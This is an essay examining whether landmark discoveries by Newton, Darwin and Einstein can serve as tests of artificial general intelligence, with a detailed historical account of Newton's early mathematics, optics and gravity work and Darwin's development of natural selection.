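# Newton, Darwin and Einstein as Measures of General Intelligence

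## What the comparison claims

Isaac Newton, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein are the standard examples of what a single human mind can achieve. Each made a landmark discovery, meaning a result that reorganised a field and that historians credit mainly to one person. Newton's is traditionally dated to 1665–66, Darwin's to 1859 and Einstein's to 1905. People have long ranked others by comparison with these three. Since 2025 they have also used the three to set a bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level general intelligence.

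*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a language model only on what people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein reached in 1915. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a meeting on 24 September 2025 at which Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the physicist David Deutsch about a future model that achieves a harder feat by working out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would join general relativity to quantum mechanics.

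Darwin comes up less often than the two physicists in these discussions, though *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), a paper on AI-driven science, lists his theory alongside Newton's laws, Einstein's relativity, Mendel's genetics and plate tectonics. The paper also says that the data often existed before the theory and that the missing part was the insight, which helps explain the appeal of such cases. If everyone had access to the facts and one person saw what they meant, it is natural to look for the difference in that person's mind.

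### What the three men found

Plague closed the university at Cambridge in 1665, and Newton, then in his early twenties, spent most of the next two years at his family's farm in Lincolnshire. There he developed much of the calculus, a method for working out how fast a changing quantity changes and what the changes add up to. He also experimented with prisms, concluded that white light is a mixture of colours, and began to ask whether the pull that brings an apple to the ground reaches as far as the Moon. He didn't publish his finished theory of gravity until 1687, in the *Principia*. In this theory, every body attracts every other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so the Earth's pull on it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker.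 An apple drops 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Moon bends away from a straight path by about 1.4 millimetres in a second, which is 3,600 times less. Newton, as Zhang notes, built on the mathematical regularities that Johannes Kepler had already found in the motions of the planets.

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin argued that living species descend from common ancestors and that natural selection is the main cause of their divergence. The mechanism needs no mathematics. Offspring differ slightly from one another and inherit some of these differences from their parents. More are born than can survive. If a drought leaves only hard seeds to eat, birds with deeper beaks are more likely to survive and breed, and their chicks tend to have deep beaks too. Over many generations, such small changes can produce new species, and organs so well suited to their use that they look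 designed. Darwin did not know how inheritance worked, but the theory as he stated it required only that some differences be inherited.

Einstein was a 26-year-old patent examiner in Bern when he published his papers of 1905. One proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets. Another explained the jitter of tiny grains in water by the impact of molecules, which gave physicists a way to show that atoms exist. The paper on special relativity assumed that everyone who moves at a steady speed measures the same speed of light. It follows that observers in relative motion disagree about time. A clock that moves past at speed v runs slow by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light, so at 87 per cent of c it ticks at half the normal rate. A short follow-up paper derived the equivalence of mass and energy, E = mc². General relativity came ten years later and describes gravity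 as a bending of space and time by matter. Among the AI proposals, Hassabis's uses general relativity, while *The Industrialization of Research* has a thought experiment in which an AI receives the data available up to 1905 and must find special relativity.

### Intelligence, genius and benchmarks

General intelligence in people is the ability that shows across many kinds of mental task. The evidence for it is a pattern in test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did better than their classmates in one school subject tended to do better in the others as well, and later psychologists found the same with vocabulary, mental arithmetic, puzzles about shapes and most other mental tests. Spearman explained the pattern by a factor that all the tests share, and he gave it the letter *g*. In its simplest form the model is

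score on test *j* = *a*ⱼ × *g* + *s*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ is the weight of the common factor in that test and *s*ⱼ is everything else that affects the score, including skills peculiar to the test and chance. IQ tests estimate *g* by adding up results on a varied set of tasks. Their publishers scale the total so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 therefore stands two standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 98 people in 100. The number is a position among other people of the same age.

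Applied to machines, "general intelligence" has the looser meaning of competence across the range of tasks that people can do. It depends on how many of those tasks a machine can do and how well, not on correlations between scores. AGI is the point at which a machine's competence reaches human level, and definitions differ on which humans set that level. Hassabis, in an interview summarised in heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, requires every cognitive ability that humans have ("And I mean all"). The AI researcher Ng (2026) writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work.

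Calling someone a genius is a judgement about what they have achieved, which other people make once they can see the achievement. In a conversation that Hassabis and Manyika (2026) published, Hassabis admires Einstein, Newton and a few others for leaps of imagination that, in hindsight, "come seemingly out of the blue". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman praising a theory itself. He ranks general relativity as perhaps "number one" among the beautiful things that humanity has figured out. Neither man mentions a test score or would need one to make these judgements.

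By contrast, a person can have a high IQ without achieving anything in particular. Marilyn vos Savant, whom the *Guinness Book of World Records* listed in the 1980s for the highest recorded IQ, became known as a magazine columnist and has made no landmark discovery. A person can also do work of genius without being famous for it. Gregor Mendel's work on the laws of inheritance was as good when he published it in 1866 as it was in 1900, but biologists largely ignored it in between.

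Expertise, the mastery of what a field already knows, is harder to separate from genius, because all three men were experts in what they studied. In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that people mistakenly think of Newton and Einstein as "scaled-up good students". Wolf was a straight-A student who could predict what examiners would ask, but when he started a doctorate he found that he was a mediocre researcher who could not challenge what he had learned. His model of a breakthrough is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, against the knowledge of his day. An expert astronomer of that time could have predicted where the planets would appear without ever raising the question. Wolf's own story is only one case, and his example of Einstein failing his first entrance examination for ETH Zurich is weak, because Einstein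 was sixteen, about two years below the usual age, and did well in mathematics and physics. The distinction doesn't depend on that example, since knowing a field's answers is plainly a different accomplishment from replacing them.

A benchmark is a task whose score stands for an ability. Researchers care about the score because of what they hope to infer from it, and Burnham (2026) writes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that a good benchmark goes beyond whether AI can do one specific task. The soundness of the inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Most AI benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers. One of the hardest is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI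 capabilities*. Wolf objects that exams of this type reward the good student, and he would prefer to see whether a model can ask the right questions about a discovery it has never encountered.

A landmark discovery can serve as a benchmark in two ways. The machine may have to make a new one, as in Altman's example, or repeat an old one that its makers have kept from it. The second kind of test is a rediscovery test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes one for relativity, in which the theory is removed from the training material and the machine is given only the earlier observations and consistency requirements.

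### The argument in five premises

People who invoke Newton, Darwin or Einstein in this way seldom spell out their reasoning. Written out in full, it has five premises.

1. The discovery was that person's own work.
2. It would not have come soon without them.
3. General intelligence was the main cause of it.
4. One best result reveals a person's ability.
5. What the result shows about a person it also shows about a machine.

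The first two premises are both claims about history and are easy to confuse. Premise 1 concerns how much of the theory came from the person whose name it bears, and how much from predecessors, correspondents, assistants and rivals. Premise 2 concerns what would have happened without that person. Suppose two people independently arrive at the same theory in the same year, which historians call a multiple discovery. Premise 1 is true of both, because each did the work alone, but premise 2 is false of both, because if either had died in childhood, the other would still have produced the theory. Premise 2 depends on the lead time, which is how much later the discovery would have come if its discoverer had never worked on it. A lead time of fifty years fits the premise, but one of six months does not. The word "soon" doesn't specify a cutoff, so anyone who relies on the argument has to choose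 one.

If both premises hold, something about the discoverer or the discoverer's situation made the difference, and according to premise 3 it was general intelligence. Other candidates include long training, freedom from other duties, stubbornness, and luck in the choice of a problem. A defender of premise 3 can accept that each of these contributed, as long as general intelligence contributed most. A discovery in physics is on its face a sign of ability in physics, but the word "general" in premise 3 makes it a sign of an ability that would show in other kinds of task too.

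Premise 4 moves from the cause of one event to the size of a lasting ability. A landmark discovery is peak performance, the best result a person has ever produced. Typical performance is what the same person produces on an ordinary attempt, and Newton, Darwin and Einstein all had ordinary attempts. A person's best result depends on their ability, but also on how many attempts they make and how widely their results vary. According to premise 4, ability matters so much more than the other two factors that an observer can judge it from the peak alone.

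Premise 5 extends the result from people to machines. Someone who could multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally in a second would have a most unusual mind. Nobody concludes the same about a pocket calculator, which can do this too, because it gets the answer by a method that requires no other ability. Anyone who accepts premise 5 must hold that landmark discoveries are different from multiplication, and that a machine could not make one by a similarly narrow method. They must also hold that the ability people display across mental tasks is the same as the breadth of competence engineers look for in a machine, or close enough for one test to measure both.

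### A strong conclusion and a weak one

Someone who accepts all five premises may draw a strong or a weak conclusion. A machine "passes" if it makes a landmark discovery, either a new one or an old one that its makers have withheld from it. The strong conclusion is that every machine that passes has general intelligence and every machine with general intelligence can pass. The weak conclusion is that passing is good evidence of general intelligence, though a machine might pass without it or have it and fail.

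Hassabis's remarks lean towards the strong version. He said that if a system could derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911, "that would be AGI", according to the translation in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. This makes passing the test sufficient for general intelligence. He also requires AGI to have all human cognitive abilities, which makes passing necessary too if "all" includes whatever Einstein had. Deutsch's answer to Altman is closer to the weak version. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts* reports his view that a model would give convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution.

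All five premises concern what a discovery shows about the ability behind it, so they support the claim that passing is sufficient for general intelligence, or at least good evidence of it. Showing that passing is necessary requires a further assumption, that anyone with general intelligence will make a landmark discovery if given the chance.

On the strong conclusion, a machine with general intelligence is certain to pass and a machine without it is certain to fail. The weak conclusion requires only that a machine with general intelligence be much more likely to pass than one without it. The ratio of these two chances of passing measures how strongly a pass counts as evidence of general intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 1 in 5 with general intelligence and 1 in 100 without it, and that an observer starts out 20 per cent confident that a certain machine has general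 intelligence. A pass multiplies the odds by 20, from 1 to 4 up to 5 to 1, and raises the observer's confidence to about 83 per cent. A failure lowers it only from 20 to about 17 per cent, because on these figures most machines with general intelligence would fail too.

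## Newton's work from 1664 to the Principia

The story of Newton's miraculous year comes largely from Newton himself. In old age he wrote that he found his method of series at the beginning of 1665, the "direct method of fluxions" (now called differentiation) that November, the theory of colours in January 1666 and the inverse method (now called integration) that May. He wrote that in 1666 he also began to think of gravity reaching as far as the Moon. He compared the force that holds the Moon in its orbit with gravity at the Earth's surface and "found them answer pretty nearly". He placed all of this work in the two plague years, which he called "the prime of my age for invention". Westfall (2004), in *Newton, Sir Isaac*, quotes the passage at length. Taken at face value, it is very strong evidence for premise 1, because it describes one young man alone producing the beginnings of nearly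 all his later science.

Newton was 75 when he wrote this account. Whiteside (1991), in *The Prehistory of the 'Principia' from 1664 to 1686*, traces it to a passage Newton crossed out in a draft letter of August 1718 to the editor Pierre Des Maizeaux. Des Maizeaux was gathering documents on Newton's quarrel with Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz over who had invented the calculus. Another *Draft letter from Sir Isaac Newton to Pierre des Maizeaux*, held by Cambridge University Library, contains additions to Newton's remarks on one of Leibniz's letters. Early dates would support Newton's claim, so he had a motive to remember his work as early. The account may still be accurate, and he sometimes checked his memory against records. Taylor, in *Henry Taylor on Isaac Newton*, prints a note of July 1699 in which Newton used his old Cambridge expense accounts to date his early work. Historians have better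 evidence than his memory, because he kept his working papers and dated many of them.

### The mathematics

Newton knew almost no higher mathematics before 1664, when he was an undergraduate at Trinity College, Cambridge. His tutor had set him to read Aristotle, but early that year, according to Westfall, he dropped the assigned books without finishing any of them and turned to Descartes, Galileo, Robert Boyle and other modern writers, apparently with no guidance. He later said that he read Descartes's *Geometry* two or three pages at a time and went back to the beginning whenever he got stuck. He learned from Descartes to describe curves by equations, and from John Wallis, an Oxford professor, to find the area under a curve by adding up infinitely many thin slices.

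His first discovery came out of Wallis in the winter of 1664–65, before the plague reached Cambridge. Wallis had found the areas under the curves y = (1 − x²)ⁿ when n is a whole number. In modern notation the areas from 0 to x are

n = 0: x

n = 1: x − x³/3

n = 2: x − 2x³/3 + x⁵/5

n = 3: x − 3x³/3 + 3x⁵/5 − x⁷/7

The curve y = (1 − x²)ⁿ is a circle when n = ½, and this was the area Wallis wanted. He had measured each area only as far as x = 1, which gave him single numbers and hid the pattern. Newton saw the pattern by letting the end point vary. The numerator in the x³ term is always n, so for the circle he made it ½. The numerators in the x⁵ term (0, 0, 1, 3 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3) follow the rule n(n − 1)/2, which gives −⅛ when n is ½. The area under the circle is therefore an infinite series that begins x − x³/6 − x⁵/40. At x = ½ these three terms come to 0.4784, and the true area is 0.4783.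 The same rule for the coefficients let him expand any power of a two-part expression, including fractional and negative powers, which is the general binomial theorem.

Newton had no proof of the binomial theorem for fractional exponents. Guicciardini (2016), in *A brief introduction to the mathematical work of Isaac Newton*, calls the step from whole numbers to fractions an act of faith, which Newton backed up by checking that his series agreed with long division and the ordinary extraction of roots. Mathematicians did not prove the theorem rigorously until the nineteenth century. By his own account, Newton used it in the summer of 1665 to calculate an area under a hyperbola to 52 figures at Boothby, a village near his family's farm.

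That autumn he began to treat a curve as the path of a moving point, which gave him a general way to find its slope. Take y = x². Suppose that x is growing at speed p and y at speed q, and let a very short time o go by. Then x becomes x + op and y becomes y + oq, and because the point is still on the curve,

y + oq = x² + 2xop + o²p²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o leaves q = 2xp + op². As o shrinks to nothing, the last term disappears and the slope q/p is 2x. Newton had also seen that finding slopes and finding areas are inverse operations, so each slope he worked out also solved a problem about areas. Several mathematicians already had theorems to this effect. According to Guicciardini, the novelty in Newton, and in Leibniz after him, was to use this fact by compiling tables of slopes and reading them backwards to get areas.

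Newton summarised his results on 13 November 1665 and then left mathematics alone for six months. He drafted a general paper twice in May 1666 and again in October. The October version, now known as *The October 1666 Tract on Fluxions*, is the best single piece of evidence for what he could do at the age of 23. With its methods and his series, he could find areas, lengths and tangents for nearly every curve that mathematicians then studied.

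Historians still dispute how much of this Newton owed to Isaac Barrow, the professor of mathematics at Cambridge. Guicciardini thinks it highly probable that Newton drew on Barrow's lectures, which also treated curves as the paths of moving points and sketched a similar rule for slopes. I. Bernard Cohen, in *Sir Isaac Newton* (Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008), thinks Barrow probably mattered less than people suppose. Newton conceded in a late draft, which The Newton Project has put online, that the lectures "might put me upon taking these things into consideration". Even if Guicciardini is right, Barrow supplied a way of picturing curves and part of a technique, and nobody has found a source for the general method.

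### Prisms

Newton had the central idea of his optics long before he finished the theory. *Of Colours*, transcribed by the Newton Project, contains his notes on the experiments. He drew a line on black paper, half blue and half red, and looked at it through a prism. The line appeared to break in two because the prism bent the blue light more than the red. He then darkened a room, let sunlight in through a small round hole and passed it through a prism to a wall 260 inches away. The Sun is about half a degree across, so rays that all bent equally would have made a round patch about 2⅓ inches wide. The patch was that wide but 7 or 8 inches long.

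He next placed a second prism five or six yards beyond the first. It too bent the blue rays more than the red, but it did not change their colours. Where the colours from several prisms overlapped, he saw white. Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of colours, which the prism separates. Philosophers had held for some two thousand years that sunlight is pure and that colours appear when something alters it.

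Westfall dates these notes to probably early 1666, close to the date Newton remembered. But he finds it "not wholly true" that Newton had the theory of colours by then, because Newton was still thinking mostly in terms of two colours, and his experiments on recombining the rays and on the colours of thin films were crude. Newton refined the theory into its final form for the lectures he gave from 1669. His 1672 letter announcing it to the Royal Society, reprinted in Ptak (2012), begins with his purchase of a prism at the start of 1666 and his surprise at what it did. Westfall points out that this account hides a more complicated route, in which Newton had already experimented with a two-coloured thread and had given up grinding special lenses because the thread convinced him they would not focus perfectly.

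The traditional account, which sets this work in the country, is also wrong, or at least too simple. The university dispersed in the summer of 1665, met again in March 1666 and dispersed again in June. Cohen says that Newton returned to Cambridge at least once that spring and wrote up his mathematics there, with the libraries at hand. He thinks Newton may have done the prism experiments in his college rooms. Westfall says that all the investigations began in Cambridge, where the books were, and that Newton's papers show no marked break when he left for the country.

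### The Moon calculation

Newton's recollections in old age differ most from his early papers when they concern gravity. By January 1665 he did have one essential tool, a measure of the force in circular motion. Descartes had taught that a body moves in a straight line unless something interferes, and that a body moving in a circle constantly tends to move away from the centre. Newton imagined a ball bouncing round the inside of a circle along the sides of a polygon, and let the number of sides grow without limit. He found that the outward tendency of a body with speed v in a circle of radius r is v²/r for each unit of mass. (Christiaan Huygens had found this before him but did not publish it until 1673.) If T is the time for one circuit, then v is 2πr/T and the outward tendency is 4π²r/T², so it is proportional to r/T².

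Newton knew Kepler's third law from an astronomy textbook by Thomas Streete. Under this law, the squares of the planets' periods (T) are proportional to the cubes of their distances from the Sun (r). A planet's striving to recede from the Sun is proportional to r/T², and replacing T² with r³ turns this into 1/r², so the striving falls off with the square of the distance. Newton could use the Moon to test whether the Earth's gravity falls off in the same way. He took the Moon to be 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so under an inverse-square law gravity at the Earth's surface should be 3,600 times the Moon's striving to recede from the Earth.

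Whiteside has reconstructed the sum. Newton first compared the Moon with a point on the equator, which the Earth's rotation carries round once a day. The Moon's circle is 60 times as large. Its period is 27.32 times as long, and the square of that is about 746½. The striving at the equator is therefore 746½/60, or about 12½, times the Moon's. Newton next compared the equator's striving with gravity. He took the Earth's radius from Galileo as 3,500 miles, each of 5,000 feet, and found that the rotation would carry a loose body outward by 5/9 of an inch in the first second. A falling body drops about 16 feet in the same time, which he made 350 times as much. Gravity at the surface is then stronger than the Moon's striving by a factor of

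12½ × 350 = 4,375

Newton wrote that gravity at the Earth's surface was "4000 times and more" as strong as the Moon's striving to recede from the Earth. The figure was too high because he used Galileo's value for the Earth's radius, 17.5 million feet. The true radius is about 20.9 million feet, or 1.194 times as large. Newton knew the Moon's distance only as a multiple of the Earth's radius, so his value for the orbit was also too small, which made the calculated striving too weak. Without his rounding, Newton's method gives about 4,300. Correcting the radius divides this by 1.194 and gives 3,600, the ratio an inverse-square law predicts for a Moon 60 Earth radii away.

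Newton was right about the Moon but could not tell from this result. "Pretty nearly" is generous for a figure more than a fifth too high, and Whiteside dates the argument on this sheet to around 1669, some years after the plague. William Whiston, who later succeeded Newton at Cambridge, reported that the bad result made Newton suspect that the Moon was held partly by gravity and partly by Descartes's vortices, whirlpools of fine matter that were supposed to carry the planets round.

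A correct figure for the Earth's size would not have given Newton universal gravitation either. Westfall observes that Newton mentions no attraction on the sheet. He was comparing gravity with a tendency to fly outwards, and he went on believing in some kind of vortex until the early 1680s. He also had no reason yet to think that the Earth pulls on an apple near its surface as if all the Earth's matter were at its centre, 4,000 miles below. In 1686 he told the astronomer Edmond Halley that he had doubted whether the inverse-square law was accurate so close to the Earth until he found a proof in 1685. Cohen accepts that the apple episode took place, while Whiteside finds nothing in Newton's papers to support the story that a falling apple led him to a universal principle. An apple could well have made him wonder about the Moon without giving him the law.

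### Hooke, Halley and the Principia

Newton's interest in planetary motion had faded by the late 1670s, until Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's new secretary, revived it. On 24 November 1679 Hooke wrote to ask what he thought of treating a planet's motion as a straight motion along the tangent combined with a pull towards the central body. Newton had instead been thinking of an outward striving and an inward gravity, each stronger in turn. Hooke's scheme had only one force, which bent a path that would otherwise be straight. In January 1680 Hooke added that the pull weakens with the square of the distance and asked what curve would result, which he couldn't work out himself. Newton solved the problem but didn't reply.

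His solution depended on Kepler's rule that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton proved that the rule must hold under any force that always points to one centre. If a body coasts in a straight line past a fixed point S, it covers equal distances in equal times. The triangles between S and these stretches of the path have equal areas, because their bases and heights are equal. If the body also receives a sudden push towards S at the end of each interval, the push moves the far corner of the next triangle parallel to the side that runs from S to the place of the push, which doesn't change the triangle's area. As the intervals become shorter, the jagged path approaches a smooth curve, and the area swept out stays proportional to the time.

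Newton could now compare the force at different points of an orbit, using the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet as a measure of time. Suppose that a planet at distance r from the Sun moves a tiny distance h across that line, and in the same time falls a distance d toward the Sun from its straight path. The time is proportional to the area, and so to rh. The distance d is proportional to the force and to the square of the time, so the force is proportional to d/(r²h²). In an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, h²/d approaches the same value at every point as h and d shrink, so the force varies as 1/r². Newton put the calculation aside and, as far as Whiteside can tell, mentioned it to no one for almost five years.

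In January 1684 the architect Christopher Wren offered a book worth 40 shillings to whichever of Halley and Hooke could bring him a proof within two months. Hooke said he had one but never produced it. That August Halley went to Cambridge and asked Newton what curve a planet would follow under an inverse-square pull. Newton answered at once that it would be an ellipse and that he had calculated it, but he could not find the paper. When he tried to redo the calculation, he failed at first. The mathematician Abraham de Moivre later reported that Newton had sketched the ellipse carelessly and confused its axes with another pair of diameters. Newton corrected the mistake and in November sent a nine-page tract to London.

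The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* explains how the nine-page tract grew into a five-hundred-page book. Shortly after sending the tract off, Newton began to consider how the forces directed towards Jupiter would affect the Sun. If the planets also pull on the Sun and on each other, no planet moves in an exact ellipse or follows the same orbit twice. Newton did not work with bodies that all attract one another until the winter of 1684–85, nearly two decades after the plague. Halley saw the book through the press, and it came out in 1687.

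Hooke wanted credit for the inverse-square rule, though he granted that the proof about the curves was entirely Newton's. Newton replied furiously that he had derived the rule from Kepler's third law some twenty years earlier, and his early papers support at least the planetary part of that claim. Halley had also derived the rule from Kepler's law by 1684, which matters more for premise 2 than for premise 1. But Newton also admitted to Halley that Hooke's letters "occasioned my finding the method of determining Figures". Whiteside similarly credits Hooke's advice to look at departures from the tangent with having "paved the way", but says Hooke failed dismally to see that this advice was not a solution.

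### The historians' verdict

All of these historians reject at least part of the legend, but none denies that Newton's early work was extraordinary. Westfall argues that the marvellous year should at least be plural, and that only hindsight can trace most of Newton's science back to it. Even so, he calls the achievement marvellous in the full sense by any standard except the legend's. Whiteside is more critical of the 1718 account, but he still uses a Latin superlative for the two years from autumn 1664 to October 1666. Cohen quotes Whiteside's earlier judgement that the rest of Newton's creative life "was largely the working out" of the ideas of that time. Whiteside was referring to mathematics, and the remark would not be true of Newton's work on gravity.

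Newton had barely started mathematics in 1664, and he learned it from a few books. Guicciardini lists six that Newton annotated in the 1660s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*, he was the world's leading mathematician by late 1666, though hardly anyone knew it. Guicciardini thinks only a handful of people in Europe could have hoped to reach the same generality. He attributes Newton's achievement to a mind "extraordinarily equipped for mathematical inventiveness", but he presents this as a feeling, and the phrase describes a gift for mathematics in particular.

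The evidence supports Premise 1 well if the discovery is the calculus. We know which books Newton used, and his tract of October 1666 went very far beyond them. The premise needs more qualification for gravity. The proofs and the final theory were Newton's, but he got the decisive way of posing the problem from Hooke and might never have written the Principia without Halley. The tract on fluxions is therefore a better example than the apple story of what one person did nearly alone in 1666.

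## Darwin's work from 1837 to the Origin of Species

Darwin's papers record more than twenty years of work on his theory, with no single miraculous year. Popular accounts describe two moments of revelation, one among the finches of the Galápagos Islands in 1835 and the other over a book by the economist Thomas Malthus in 1838. Historians can check both stories against the notebooks, pocket journal and thousands of letters Darwin wrote at the time. Much of his work drew on other people's knowledge, so Premise 1, that the discovery was the person's own work, is harder to defend for Darwin's theory than for Newton's calculus.

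### The Galápagos birds

Darwin sailed round the world on HMS *Beagle* from December 1831 to October 1836 and spent five weeks in the Galápagos. The historian Frank Sulloway (2024) points out in *That Darwin Converted to Evolutionary Theory During His Historic Galápagos Islands Visit* that Darwin was still a creationist at the time and did not label most of his birds by island. The finches' beaks differed so much that he thought the birds belonged to several families.

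In January 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told the Zoological Society of London that the birds Darwin had taken for blackbirds, "gross-bills" and finches were all ground finches, a new group of 12 species. In March he met Darwin and convinced him that different islands had different species of birds. Darwin's first notes on the possibility of species change date from the same month. Common descent, unlike separate creation, could explain why neighbouring islands had different but closely similar species, if a few birds had once reached the islands and their descendants had changed separately on each. Gould knew the birds far better than Darwin did, but he didn't conclude from them that species change.

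The Galápagos finches did not give Darwin the idea of natural selection. He knew too little about what each species ate to explain its beak, and Sulloway (2024) notes in *That Darwin's Galápagos Finches Inspired His Most Important Evolutionary Insights* that the *Origin* doesn't mention the finches.

### Natural selection as an argument

Darwin opened his first notebook on transmutation, then the usual word for evolution, in July 1837, and he had filled four by July 1839. In them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Darwin*, he began with a general theory that species descend from common ancestors, then looked for a cause inside living things that would make them grow more complex and diverse. In the autumn of 1838 he dropped this search and turned to the outside pressures that keep populations down.

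Reading Malthus prompted the change. John van Wyhe (2007), in *Mind the gap*, dates the reading to 28 September 1838. Malthus had argued that the human population, if unchecked, grows exponentially and outruns its food supply. Darwin applied this to every species. If each pair of birds raises four young to adulthood and then dies, the population doubles every generation, and one pair has about two million descendants after twenty generations. Since bird populations don't grow like this for long, most young birds must die before they breed. This gave Darwin the premise that parents have more young than can survive. His other three premises were that individuals vary, that offspring tend to inherit the differences, and that some differences affect which young survive. It follows from all four that helpful differences become more common from one generation to the next.

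Even a small advantage can spread through a population. Suppose that one bird in a thousand has a deeper beak, and that such birds leave 1 per cent more surviving young than the others. If the young resemble their parents, deep-beaked birds make up half the population after about 700 generations. Darwin argued in words, without this calculation, and spent the first three chapters of the *Origin* on the premises. Nobody could watch natural selection at work, as Ben Bradley points out, so its credibility depended on the laws of variation, inheritance and the struggle for existence, whose effects people could observe.

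Darwin took most of the premises from others. He learned about variation and inheritance from breeders and gardeners, whom he questioned in person and with a printed list of questions. From Malthus he took the idea that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. The geologist Charles Lyell had taught him that small changes add up to large ones over immense stretches of time, which the argument needs to explain new species as well as better-adapted old ones. Darwin also knew that breeders create new races by choosing which animals to mate. But he wrote in *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (Darwin, 1958) that it remained "for some time a mystery" how selection could work in nature, where nobody chooses the mates. His own step was to see that the struggle to survive would have the same effect as a breeder's choices. A few earlier writers had said something similar, but Darwin doesn't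 seem to have got the idea from them.

Darwin's notebooks suggest that he reached this step more slowly than he describes in the *Autobiography*, where it comes as soon as he reads Malthus. In his entry for 28 September, he compared the pressure of population to a hundred thousand wedges, which force well-adapted forms into the gaps in nature and push out weaker ones. About two months later he first listed the principles together: grandchildren resemble their grandfathers, small changes tend to occur, and parents produce more young than can be supported. In December he made a clear comparison between the breeder's work and nature's.

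Howard Gruber, a psychologist who had studied under Jean Piaget, examined the notebooks in detail for his book *Darwin on Man* (1974) and rejected the idea that creativity comes in a sudden flash. According to The New York Sun's *Howard Gruber, 82, Studied Creative Process*, he found that natural selection came out of a continual process in which Darwin re-examined his data and tested new ideas against them. Teachers College, Columbia University's *A Book That Shaped Science* quotes Gruber's description of a person who "constructed and reconstructed the theory" in a series of steps. An insight could be sudden and still be slow to reach the page, but Darwin wrote down half-formed thoughts freely in these private notebooks. If he had seen the whole argument on 28 September, it is odd that he waited two months to write it out.

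### What the theory still lacked

Darwin wrote a 35-page pencil sketch of the theory in June 1842 and expanded it to 230 pages in 1844. That July he asked his wife to spend £400 on having someone improve and publish the essay if he died. He evidently thought the essay was important but needed more work.

Natural selection explains how a species adapts to its surroundings, but it does not by itself explain why one species should split into several that grow more and more unlike. This was a large gap in Darwin's theory, and he later found it astonishing that he had overlooked it. The solution came to him in his carriage: descendants of a successful species do better if they live in different ways. For example, in a crowded population of birds that all eat medium-sized seeds, those that can manage larger or smaller seeds have less competition. Darwin called this the principle of divergence.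 Love (2024), in *That Darwin's Theory Was Essentially Complete*, argues that the principle radically changed Darwin's thinking in 1856, and doubts that the theory was ever "essentially complete".

Sterile insects were another difficulty. Worker ants leave no offspring, so it was hard to see how selection could have shaped their bodies and instincts. Darwin called this his "greatest special difficulty" in 1848 and decided in November 1854 that he had solved it. His solution was that selection could act on the family. A queen whose workers serve the nest well leaves more fertile offspring, which pass on the tendency to produce such workers.

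Darwin even changed how he pictured selection. In his sketch of 1842 and essay of 1844, he imagined a being, wiser than any human breeder, who picks out the best variations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, "Nature" has taken over all of this being's work in the long manuscript he began in 1856.

Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2018), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Approaches to the Development of Darwin's Origin of Species*, looked for the effect of these years in Darwin's reading. They trained a topic model on the English non-fiction in his reading lists. The model treats each text as a mixture of topics, each of which is a pattern of word frequencies. They then measured how surprising the mixture in each of his own texts would be to someone who knew only the books he had read so far:

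surprise = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* in Darwin's text and *q*ᵢ is its share in the reading. A topic that fills 20 per cent of the text but only 5 per cent of the reading adds 0.2 × log₂ 4, or 0.4 bits. The *Origin* turned out to be closer to what Darwin had read by 1859 than the two early drafts were to what he had read when he wrote them. This suggests that the later reading mattered to the book. It is weak evidence about cause, because a longer reading list covers more subjects anyway, and Darwin may have chosen books to suit what he already planned to write.

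### The dispute over the delay

Many historians have thought that Darwin had a publishable theory by the early 1840s and held it back out of fear. If they are right, much of the twenty years before he published is evidence more of his fear than of how he made the discovery. Gruber himself argued that Darwin was afraid of persecution and ridicule. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in 1977 that fear had counted at least as much as the need for more evidence. Adrian Desmond and James Moore made fear the central theme of their 1991 biography, in which Darwin is terrified of losing his respectability. The best-known evidence is a letter of January 1844 to the botanist Joseph Hooker, in which Darwin admits to believing that species change and adds that "it is like confessing a murder".

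Van Wyhe thinks this was a joke. He searched Darwin's correspondence for words such as "murder", "hanged" and "torture", and reports that every non-literal use was comic exaggeration. He also lists about thirty people who knew before 1858 that Darwin believed in evolution, including the village schoolmaster, who earned £2 for making a clean copy of the 1844 essay. When Darwin did hold something back, as with his views on human origins, he later said so in print. Van Wyhe finds no account from anyone who knew Darwin that he delayed the *Origin* out of fear.

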